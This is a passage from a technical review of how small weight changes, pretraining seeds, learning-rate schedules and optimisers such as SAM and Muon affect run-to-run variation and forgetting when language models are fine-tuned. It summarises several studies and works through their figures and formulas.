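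The effects in OLMo-1B were much smaller. Across 28 conditions, some of which changed the batch order, the copies disagreed on 2.3% of first-choice tokens after 200 steps, and 66% of generated passages were identical. Between 0.2% and 1.5% of answers changed, depending on the benchmark. By step 1,000, the average difference in loss had more than halved, but the copies still disagreed on the same percentage of tokens. The model's size may not explain the smaller effects, because its peak learning rate was also 40 times lower than the small model's and it had already had a long pretraining.

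All these experiments continued pretraining instead of fine-tuning a model on a task. The models kept predicting the next token of general text, with no new output layer and with Adam's averages carried over instead of reset to zero. The 35.7% figure therefore does not estimate how a tiny weight change affects a fine-tuned model. The OLMo-1B results are probably a closer guide, because the model's peak learning rate of 0.00002 is the same one Mosbach and colleagues used to fine-tune BERT.

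Liu and colleagues trained OLMo-1B using Muon, a newer optimiser, for most of its weights. At step 1,000, they compared the effect of a single perturbation to the weights or the optimiser's averages with that of a different stream of training data. After another 200 steps, the perturbations had changed at most 1.9% of the model's first-choice tokens, while the different data had changed 8.7%. This supports the expectation that a tiny change to the starting weights matters less in fine-tuning than a new seed that changes the data order.

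### Damping the growth

Liu and colleagues also tried to suppress the growth. They trained a model normally and used their score to find its most sensitive periods. Then they trained again, and during those periods they lowered the learning rate, shrank m, slowed changes in v and limited the size of each update. Averaged over the whole run, the learning rate was only 2.4% lower.

The table shows the effect of the same 10⁻⁵ weight perturbation 200 steps after the sensitive checkpoint. The method in the middle row uses gradient sizes instead of the sensitivity score to determine when to damp.

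| Training | Disagreement on the first-choice token | Benchmark answers changed | Generated passages unchanged | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Adam | 35.7% | 16.2% | 0.8% | 3.919 |
| Damping timed by gradient size | 0.76% | 0.13% | 80.5% | 4.028 |
| Damping timed by sensitivity score | 0.83% | 0.07% | 88.3% | 4.030 |

Damping made the model far more consistent, but it raised the loss by 0.11 nats, which means the model gave the right token about 10% less probability. Each damped training step also took about a fifth longer. Stronger damping brought the copies even closer together but doubled the increase in loss. SPAM and cautious AdamW, two existing variants of Adam that aim to make training more stable, left the disagreement at 35–39%.

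The two timing methods gave such similar results that the damping itself must account for most of the benefit. Since the 200 steps after the sensitive checkpoint fell within a damped period, the copies had less chance to separate. Liu and colleagues didn't test damping in fine-tuning, where lower accuracy on the task might outweigh the gain in consistency.

### From weights to answers

A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token, only the order of the top scores matters. A token that leads the runner-up by a margin μ stays on top as long as every logit changes by less than μ/2. A small change to the weights can therefore change which token the model picks when the top scores are nearly tied, while leaving its choice the same when the margin is large.

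Such a flip barely changes the average loss. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 40.1% and 39.9%, and a small change swaps these values. The model now picks a different token, but if one of the two is correct, the loss at that position changes by only 0.005 nats. The correct token gains probability at some positions and loses it at others, so much of this effect cancels in the average.

A large change in the weights can also have little effect on the loss because, to a first approximation, the loss changes only when the weights move along its gradient. Two copies can move far apart in other directions while their average loss stays nearly the same and their logits for particular inputs change considerably.

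Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. In one case, 28 of 200 answers changed but accuracy stayed at 56%. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, accuracy would typically shift by about 2.6 percentage points and would stay exactly the same about 15% of the time, so the unchanged score was partly luck.

Generated text has no such cancellation, because one flipped token can change everything after it. In the damped model, 0.83% of tokens flipped. If those flips were independent, 59% of 64-token passages would stay the same. The actual figure was 88%, probably because near-ties are less common in text generated by always choosing the most probable token. With ordinary Adam, more than a third of first choices differed, and almost no passage stayed the same.

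A fine-tuned classifier usually gives one answer per example, so a flip in one case can't affect the next. In a model fine-tuned to write reports or code, one flipped token can change the text that follows. But near-ties explain flips only when the logits change little. Larger differences between runs can also reverse confident answers, as Hamman and colleagues found when they changed the fine-tuning seed.

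## Do pretrained models with equal loss fine-tune equally well?

A new pretraining seed usually makes little difference to a fine-tuned model's score on ordinary test data, but it can make a large difference on data unlike the fine-tuning examples. A new seed is a much bigger change than the perturbations in the last two sections, because models pretrained from different seeds usually end up in different loss basins.

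### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in such a procedure favours the models that will do better on other data. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many equally good solutions, but x − y is 0 if both numbers are 5, and 8 if they are 9 and 1. Anyone who later needs x − y will get an answer that depends on which solution they found.

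When a training procedure is underspecified, runs that differ only in their seed fail in different ways. A biased data set causes a different kind of failure. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that look cancerous, and a model trained on photographs of them can learn to rely on the ink. Since the ink helps to predict the label in those photographs, training rewards using it in every run, and all the runs should fail in the same way on unmarked skin.

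D'Amour and colleagues took five BERT-Large checkpoints that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, and fine-tuned each one 20 times on MNLI, a large inference task. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on test data from the same kinds of text as the training data.

They then ran stress tests, which target particular weaknesses. Some added spelling errors or an empty phrase such as "and true is true" to the sentences. Another, HANS, used word-overlap pairs like those Juneja and colleagues tested. On most of the tests, scores varied much more than on MNLI, and MNLI accuracy predicted them poorly. Its rank correlation with the stress-test score was below 0.2 on nine of the 12 tests and never above 0.43.

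### Splitting the variance between two seeds

Each of these scores depends on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. Suppose that three checkpoints differ only in pretraining seed, and that someone fine-tunes each of them three times:

| Checkpoint | First run | Second run | Third run | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 4 |
| B | 76 | 78 | 74 | 76 | 4 |
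| C | 71 | 75 | 73 | 73 | 4 |

Only the fine-tuning seed changes within a row, so that seed contributes the within-row sample variance of 4. The three row averages have a sample variance of 9, but some of this also comes from fine-tuning, because an average of three runs keeps a third of the variance of a single run. Subtracting 4/3 from 9 leaves about 7.7 for the pretraining seed, or 66% of the total variance of 11.7.

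Researchers often report an F statistic instead. This is the variance of the averages times the number of runs per checkpoint, divided by the variance within rows, which here is 9 × 3 / 4 = 6.75. With n runs per checkpoint, the pretraining seed's share of the variance is

share = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n)

Applying this formula to the F statistics of D'Amour and colleagues, with n = 20, gives the following shares for some of their tests.

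| Test | F | Share from the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 1.7 | 3% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 20.2 | 49% |
| HANS | 5.0 | 16% |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.0 | 36% |
| Added negation | 19.6 | 48% |
| Spelling errors | 25.1 | 55% |

These shares of the variance are rough because they come from only five checkpoints. The pretraining seed hardly mattered on the test data closest to the training data, but it mattered about as much as the fine-tuning seed on several of the other test sets. A large share doesn't imply a large effect. For example, the pretraining seed accounts for about half of the variance on MNLI's other kinds of text, but all 100 models scored within a point of each other there.

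The five checkpoints differed before fine-tuning. Their overall scores on StereoSet, a benchmark that scores language models higher for rejecting nonsense and not favouring stereotypes, spanned 3.35 points. That was a wider range than the top six models on the public leaderboard spanned, even though those models differed in size, design and training data. Some differences remained after fine-tuning. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the checkpoints to work out whom a pronoun refers to, models from the same checkpoint tended to rely on gender stereotypes to a similar degree.

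### Repeating pretraining many times

Five checkpoints are few, but repeating pretraining takes a lot of computation. Each of the 25 MultiBERTs pretraining runs took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint five times on each of eight GLUE tasks and averaged the five scores. Averaging cuts the variance from fine-tuning to a fifth, which makes differences between checkpoints easier to see.

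Sellam and colleagues compared their 25 new checkpoints with the original BERT, whose score on most tasks fell between their lowest and highest. A single new checkpoint could therefore have looked either better or worse than the original. But the original beat all 25 on QQP and did worse than all 25 on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage. The seed may not be the only reason for these two exceptions, because Sellam and colleagues used a slightly different recipe and could not reproduce the original exactly. They also devised the Multi-Bootstrap, a resampling method for comparing training procedures when both the seeds and the test examples are random.

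*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the main resource for models that generate text. It extends Pythia, a family of openly released language models, to ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run's random seed set both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent across the runs of each size. The only two outliers were runs of the largest model, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss, which would have given some warning to anyone watching it. Statistics of the weights also distinguished these two runs long before their scores fell, but didn't reliably predict the final scores until about step 120,000 of 143,000.

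The runs agreed much less on individual answers than on averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between runs of the same size settled at about 0.5, which means that two runs choose the same answer about five times in eight on questions with four equally common answers. The models were pretrained but not fine-tuned, so these results show how much the starting points differ, but not how much of that difference remains after fine-tuning.

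Larger models are harder to study in this way. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter language models but did not release the checkpoints.

### Learning a map of the world

The most detailed evidence that models with equal loss can be unequal starting points for fine-tuning comes from small models trained on synthetic data. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 transformers that differed only in their seed, each with six layers and between one and two million parameters. They trained the models on geometric facts about 5,175 cities on a flat map, such as the distance between city 6400 and city 8995. The text identified the cities by number and never gave their coordinates, so a model had to infer where they were.

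Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on a new task. Given four cities, a model had to find the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixed cities from the two groups. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

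The mixed questions require a single consistent map. Suppose a model has an accurate map of each region, but one map is rotated 40 degrees relative to the other. The model will get every angle within a region right, because both lines are rotated together, but an angle between an American line and a European one will be 40 degrees off. The fine-tuning examples can't reveal the error, since they never compare lines from different regions.

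Final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but each model's best accuracy on mixed questions during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Random guessing gives 6%, and always choosing the most common angle gives 10%. Yang and Park count a model as generalising only if it scores above 20.5%, because models whose pretraining never related the two regions could reach 20%. By this standard, 216 of the 278 models failed to generalise, and only 15 reached 30%.

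Loss only weakly predicted which models would do well. Its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions was −0.41, so it explained about 17% of the variance. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were among the best 15, about as many as random selection would give. Accuracy on ordinary questions didn't identify the best models either. Median accuracy was 89%, and many models that did well on these questions failed on mixed ones.

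To remove even the small differences in loss, Yang and Park took a checkpoint from each of 266 runs when its held-out loss first reached 0.96. They fine-tuned these checkpoints for half the usual time, and accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 8% to 45%. These scores correlated at 0.84 with those from the final checkpoints, so the ranking was largely in place by the time the loss reached 0.96.

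They also fine-tuned seven of the checkpoints with 14 seeds each. The table gives the accuracy on mixed questions.

| Checkpoint | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 22.8% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 12.9% | 30.8% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

The pretraining seed accounts for 89.9% of the variance in this grid, but that figure is too high for a typical set of checkpoints, because Yang and Park chose these seven to cover the whole range from best to worst. With 43 randomly chosen checkpoints and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%. The standard deviation was 3.6 points between checkpoints and 2.1 points between fine-tuning runs of the same checkpoint. Two typical checkpoints therefore differ far less in accuracy than the sevenfold range between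 the extremes of a large collection.

The design also limited the effect of the fine-tuning seed. That seed changed only the data order, because the models wrote their answers as text and needed no new output layer. The pretraining seed would probably account for a smaller share of the variation in results with BERT, where the fine-tuning seed also sets the initial weights of a new output layer.

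Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten pretraining runs with the data orders of the same ten and pretrained all 90 new combinations. A run's original score barely predicted how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other initial weights. A good run therefore did not come from a lucky initialisation or a lucky data order alone. Dodge and colleagues found something similar for fine-tuning seeds. Both studies ran each combination only once, so some of the apparent interaction between initial weights and data order could be other noise.

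### Copying a good map into a poor model

Yang and Park suspected that the difference came from the models' representations, the patterns of internal activity that stand for each city. They first tested whether a correct map would be enough by converting each city's true coordinates into a vector and adding it to the model's internal activity throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates, accuracy stayed at 17%. Each city still had a unique and consistent position, so the improvement depended on the positions being correct.

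This result is an upper limit and does not show what pretraining can achieve, because the models used the added coordinates directly instead of learning their own map. Without those coordinates at test time, their accuracy fell to chance or below.

A more realistic test used representation distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's internal activity. Yang and Park took one of the three best models as the teacher and two poor ones as recipients. They continued pretraining each recipient with an extra term in the loss:

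‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here h₅ is the activity after the fifth layer when the model reads the text x. The term is zero if the recipient's activity matches the teacher's exactly. They kept this term during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the recipients to match the teacher's predicted probabilities for the next token, which copies the teacher's outputs but not its internal activity.

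| Treatment | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Copying outputs, with five times the weight | 11.0% | 10.4% |
| Copying representations before fine-tuning only | 13% | 10% |
| Copying representations before and during fine-tuning | 28.0% | 27.1% |

Copying outputs brought the recipients' predictions closer to the teacher's but did not help them generalise. Two models can therefore agree on most of the pretraining text and still differ in how well they adapt to a new task, so comparing their predictions on that text might not show which is the better starting point.

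The fourth row weakens the claim that the starting representation determines the result. Recipient A reached 20% early in fine-tuning but fell back to 13% without the teacher's continued influence. Much of the benefit therefore depended on guiding the representation during fine-tuning, not only on starting from a better one.

Yang and Park also used 274 models as teachers for a single poor recipient, and every teacher helped, including the poor ones. The recipient's score correlated with the teacher's score (0.70), but only when they had fine-tuned the teacher with a penalty on changes to its representations. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the gains did not rise with the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning (the correlation was −0.21). Yang and Park argue that ordinary fine-tuning can reshape a representation, so its result reflects more than the quality of the starting point.

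The penalty also made poor checkpoints easier to detect. Under ordinary fine-tuning, most models could fit the examples whether or not their map was consistent. With the penalty, models that could learn the task only by rebuilding their map had trouble learning it. Accuracy on ordinary questions now ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

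Predicting success before any fine-tuning was harder. The best predictor was how well a simple linear formula could recover the correct angle from the pretrained model's internal activity. The top tenth of models on this measure included seven of the 15 best after fine-tuning, compared with two for the lowest-loss tenth. Measures of the map's overall shape had almost no predictive value, so it remains unclear which property of the representation matters.

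### The same test in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the distillation experiment in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, using the ten pretraining runs available at each size. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts about which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 of the 400 people, the training text also included questions about the person's country. They tested the models on the countries of the other 160, which required combining two facts.

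With one fine-tuning run per checkpoint, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% in the smaller model and from 30% to 54% in the larger one. If the test has one question per person, independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 3.5 points in the smaller model. The best and worst of ten equally good models would then typically differ by about 11 points, which is the range Yang and Park found. The larger model's 24-point range is about twice what such errors could explain, but it also includes differences between fine-tuning runs.

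The evidence that copying representations helps is stronger, because Yang and Park used four fine-tuning seeds for each of the main comparisons. In the smaller model, copying raised the weakest checkpoint from 22% to 40%, while keeping the checkpoint's own representation stable gave 26%. In the larger model, they used two weak checkpoints and two teachers. Copying from layers 20 and 22 of the model's 24 raised the first checkpoint from 28% to between 47% and 56%, and the second from 37% to between 48% and 55%. Copying from earlier layers helped little more than keeping the representation stable, and in some settings did worse.

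However, one of the two teachers for the larger model scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, close to the weaker recipient's own score, so a useful teacher was not always a good starting point for fine-tuning. The Pythia results show that copying another run's representations can improve a model, but they don't establish that differences in representation explain why some seeds fine-tune better than others. Yang and Park also don't identify the weak checkpoints. If the weak checkpoints include the two 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes, part of the contrast is between normal and damaged pretraining rather than between models with equal loss.

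The evidence that loss can hide large differences therefore still rests mainly on very small models and a synthetic map. The test was also demanding, since most of the 278 models failed it completely. Other pretraining recipes might make the seed matter less. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image networks from random weights of different sizes. With a low learning rate and a basic optimiser, test accuracy varied by 26.5 points depending on the size of the initial weights, even though all the networks fitted the training data. With a well-tuned recipe, the difference disappeared. This evidence is only indirect, because they varied the size of the weights instead of the seed and did no fine-tuning.

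### Where the pretraining seed matters little

Models of DNA are a contrasting case. In *Pruning DNA Sequence*, Satter, Islam and Islam (2026) developed a way to pretrain with less compute by dropping each stretch of DNA once the model predicts it well enough. To check that their results were repeatable, they fine-tuned one checkpoint with three seeds. They also pretrained with three seeds and fine-tuned each resulting checkpoint once. The table gives the standard deviations of the Matthews correlation, multiplied by 100. GUE, NT-18 and Genomic Benchmarks are collections of tasks such as finding the sites that control a gene.

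| Model and pretraining data | Benchmark | Three fine-tuning seeds | Three pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2, many species | GUE | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| DNABERT-2, human | GUE | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, human | GUE | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, human | NT-18 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| HyenaDNA, human | Genomic Benchmarks | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The last column includes variation from fine-tuning as well as pretraining, because each new checkpoint also went through its own fine-tuning run. Its figures are similar to those in the column before, whereas they would be about twice as large if the pretraining seed had dominated as it did on the map of cities. The average variance is 0.130 in the last column and 0.098 in the one before, which suggests that pretraining accounts for only about a quarter of the total. With three runs per figure, the true share could easily be zero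 or more than half. Either way, the total spread is small, at no more than 0.6 points.

Satter and colleagues repeated pretraining for only one of their lower-compute settings, so the full recipe could behave differently. Each score is also an average over 7 to 27 tasks. A checkpoint that is better at some tasks and worse at others could get the same average as the other checkpoints, and a laboratory that needs only one task might see a larger difference. The tasks use ordinary held-out data, and on the comparable MNLI test, the pretraining seed accounted for only about 3% of the variance among the 100 BERT models, far less than on most of the stress tests.

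## Does longer pretraining make a model more fragile to fine-tune?

Longer pretraining can make a language model more fragile, meaning that the same change to its weights destroys more of what it had learned. In some small models, the damage outweighs the benefit of the extra pretraining. But the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser also affect how fragile a model becomes.

Fragility in this sense differs from the sensitivity in earlier sections, where two runs from nearly the same weights diverged. Two copies of a model can diverge while both keep their abilities, or every fine-tuning run can lose the same ability in the same way. Researchers measure fragility by comparing a model before and after a change, rather than comparing two changed copies with each other.

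### When more pretraining gave a worse model

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took a series of checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned them on conversations that teach a model to be helpful and harmless. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best instruction-following results, and they averaged three runs. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining text.

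After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on ARC, a test of school science questions. Its overall performance fell to that of a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call such a decline catastrophic overtraining, and in OLMo-1B it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. When they fine-tuned the model to interpret images, that skill kept improving with longer pretraining, but everyday physical reasoning got worse.

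The checkpoints all came from a single pretraining run, so a gap of 2–3% could partly reflect the peculiarities of that run. The learning rate also fell during the run, so the later checkpoint had both more training text and a lower learning rate.

A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but it may decline after pretraining on more text. OLMo-1B began to decline at roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter, and a model seven times larger would reach that ratio at about 17 trillion tokens. Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, so some widely used models come close. But it isn't known whether this ratio determines when the decline begins.

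### Adding noise to the weights

To remove the confusion with the learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch, with 15 million to 90 million parameters and 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Every run lowered its learning rate to zero by the end, so no model stopped partway through its schedule. They then added random noise to the finished weights θ:

θ̃ = θ + ε, where ε is drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

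N is a normal distribution with mean zero, and Σ is the covariance of the distribution from which the model's initial weights were drawn. The noise is therefore γ times as large as those weights. Kwok and colleagues measured perturbations on a similar scale, but they trained the perturbed networks further, whereas Springer and colleagues measured the damage immediately.

They measured the effect of the noise by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on ordinary web text. For any fixed γ, the noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining, which they call progressive sensitivity.

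Progressive sensitivity doesn't always make the final model worse, because longer pretraining also lowers the model's perplexity before noise is added. At first this improvement is larger than the increase in damage from the noise, but later it is smaller. As pretraining gets longer, perplexity after the noise therefore falls and then rises. With more noise, it starts rising earlier.

The same pattern arises in a much simpler model that Springer and colleagues could analyse exactly, a two-layer linear network that learns to reproduce a fixed matrix. The matrix is made up of d features with strengths s₁ > s₂ > …, and training picks them up one at a time, strongest first. If every weight then receives independent noise with standard deviation γ, learning feature n changes the expected loss by

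sₙ(2dγ² − sₙ)

The term −sₙ² is the reduction in loss from learning the feature. The term 2dγ²sₙ is the extra damage from noise. Each layer's weights multiply the noise in the other layer, and the weights for a feature are close to zero until the network learns it. If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, then 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 then lowers the noisy loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in pretraining, only weak features are left to learn, so more training eventually makes the noisy network worse.

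A second theorem replaces the noise with fine-tuning on a matrix that has the same features at different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature to its new strength and leaves the unlearned ones at zero. If the new strength is more than twice the old one, the network ends up further from the old strength than if it had never learned the feature. However, longer pretraining always helps with the new task in this linear network, because fine-tuning can adjust only features learned in pretraining. The theorem can therefore explain why OLMo-1B lost general abilities, but not why its AlpacaEval score fell.

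### Fixed and tuned learning rates

Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned their small models on tasks such as mathematics problems, Python code and film reviews, because fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random. With a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised web-text perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer. At high learning rates, web-text perplexity after fine-tuning again fell and then rose as pretraining got longer, and sometimes perplexity on the fine-tuning task did too.

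A fixed learning rate may suit a short pretraining run better than a long one, which would make this comparison unfair. When the researchers chose the best rate for each checkpoint, the decline became less common but didn't disappear. In the model with 30 million parameters, very long pretraining still hurt performance on two of six fine-tuning tasks, RTE and a question-sorting task called TREC. Perplexity on web text eventually got worse after fine-tuning on four of the six.

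A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage, but it can also stop the model from learning the new task well. If the best rate for the task falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, a developer can lower the rate and the model will still learn the task well. If the best rate stays the same or falls slowly, the developer has to accept either more damage or less learning.

### More text or a lower learning rate?

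Later studies connect fragility to sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the trained weights. Some researchers measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, and others by its trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions.

In many networks, the curvature of the loss rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Above this limit, gradient descent overshoots. Halving the learning rate doubles the limit, so training can settle in a region of higher curvature. Nobody has established that large language models follow this rule exactly, since their training uses random batches and optimisers that rescale each update.

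Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate causes much of the fragility that Springer and colleagues attributed to longer pretraining. Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. The model's sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate also caused much more forgetting in checkpoints saved after the pretraining rate began to fall. Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model with a similar schedule, showed the same late rise in sharpness.

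Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Springer and colleagues had used nearly the same test, so the later measurement mainly adds information about timing. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

The controlled experiments rule out an unfinished schedule as the cause, because those small models all finished with a learning rate of zero and still became more fragile with more text. But the experiments don't fully separate the amount of text from the time spent at low learning rates, because stretching the schedule over more text also adds steps at low rates.

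A more direct test is to change the learning-rate schedule and keep the text the same. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and searching for the best fine-tuning rate for each one. The table compares a constant learning rate with the best of six schedules that lowered the rate. The best schedule is chosen separately for each measure, which makes it harder for the constant rate to come out ahead.

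| Model | Change in pretraining loss | Change in benchmark score before fine-tuning | Change in score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

A constant learning rate during pretraining gave a worse base model but a better fine-tuned one. Each gain is small enough that a different random seed could explain it. But the constant rate came first in all six of Yano and colleagues' comparisons, including three with an extra stage of training between pretraining and fine-tuning. Each comparison had six or seven alternatives, so this result would rarely happen by chance. The schedules that lowered the rate made the 1-billion-parameter model two to three times as sharp, and sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (a correlation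 of −0.71 across a handful of schedules).

### Pretraining for a flatter valley

A short calculation shows why sharpness should matter. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, and that pretraining ended near a minimum of its own loss. For small changes, the rise in pretraining loss is then

forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move, H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss, and κ is the curvature of that loss in the direction of the move. If the weights move a distance of 2, a curvature of 0.05 adds 0.1 to the loss, and a curvature of 0.25 adds 0.5.

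In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether flatter models forget less. Three of them had also worked on the original overtraining study. They compared AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, but it roughly doubles the computation.

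The experiments covered more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. The models had 20 million to 150 million parameters and were pretrained on up to 192 billion tokens. A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new, so the experiments compared models that had reached the same loss on the new task. In models with 60 million parameters pretrained on 192 billion tokens, learning to write code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM.

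SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining text. It also held when the base models had equal pretraining loss, so it wasn't just a result of SAM progressing more slowly and stopping before the fragile stage.

Two simpler changes to AdamW had a similar effect. Raising the peak learning rate reduced forgetting even when it made the base model worse, and shortening the final learning rate decay also reduced forgetting. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest period Watts and colleagues tried, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

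They also checked the formula against their fine-tuned models. It usually overestimated forgetting, especially after long pretraining or with high fine-tuning rates, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. Curvature in the direction of fine-tuning rose with more pretraining text under both optimisers, but more slowly under SAM.

To try the method on a larger model, Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard optimiser. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version had a slightly lower average benchmark score, 42.9 against 43.2. It then lost 31% less of its score than the standard version after fine-tuning on one set of mathematics problems, 22% less on another and 35% less on a set of instructions. SAM gave no improvement after fine-tuning on texts about music, and they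 don't know why. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, which changes them without any training, also did 40% less damage to the SAM version.

### When the better pretraining optimiser becomes the worse one

An optimiser can help or hurt depending on the amount of pretraining. Muon, which Liu and colleagues used in their OLMo-1B experiments, updates each weight matrix as a whole, by an equal amount in all the matrix's main directions. It usually reaches a lower pretraining loss than AdamW, and developers have used it or its variants for some leading models.

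Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared Muon and AdamW in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. For each model size and amount of pretraining text, they took each optimiser's model with the lowest pretraining loss and fine-tuned it at many learning rates. They then compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each model could reach.

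Muon had a lower pretraining loss than AdamW every time. With little pretraining text, it also matched or beat AdamW after fine-tuning, but with enough text AdamW did better. The table gives the smallest amount of pretraining text, in tokens per parameter, at which AdamW did better on each fine-tuning data set. Alpaca contains instructions, GSM8K and StackMathQA contain mathematics, and MusicPile contains texts about music.

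| Model size | Alpaca | GSM8K | MusicPile | StackMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The amount of text doubled from one setting to the next, so each figure is precise only to within a factor of two, but the trend with model size is still clear. The largest models had reached the crossover on all four data sets by about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for how much pretraining uses computation efficiently.

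Tests with random noise suggest why the reversal happens. At every model size and amount of text, it took more noise to raise the loss of the AdamW models by a given amount than that of the Muon models, typically 1.4 times as much. The Muon models' lower starting loss made up for this at first, but as the amount of pretraining text increased, that advantage shrank and the extra damage to them grew.

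Li and colleagues also found the reversal when they used either of two standard methods of limiting forgetting, mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data or penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for pretraining. In models with 60 million parameters, these methods could delay the crossover from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter. AdamW still did better at the largest amounts of text, with one exception on StackMathQA.

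They trace the difference to what they call the margin-to-spread ratio, which is the gap between the right token's logit and the average wrong one, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong ones. If the right logit is 12 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the ratio is 4. Across 72 models, those with a higher ratio tolerated more noise (a rank correlation of 0.83). As the amount of pretraining text increased, the ratio shifted in favour of AdamW.

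Their theory covers less than this. They prove that, for one training step in a simple linear memory, the ratio shifts from favouring Muon towards favouring plain gradient descent as the number of facts grows. The proof doesn't include AdamW. When they simulated a first AdamW step in the same memory, AdamW gained on Muon but never overtook it in the range they tested.

### Does fragility widen the run-to-run spread?

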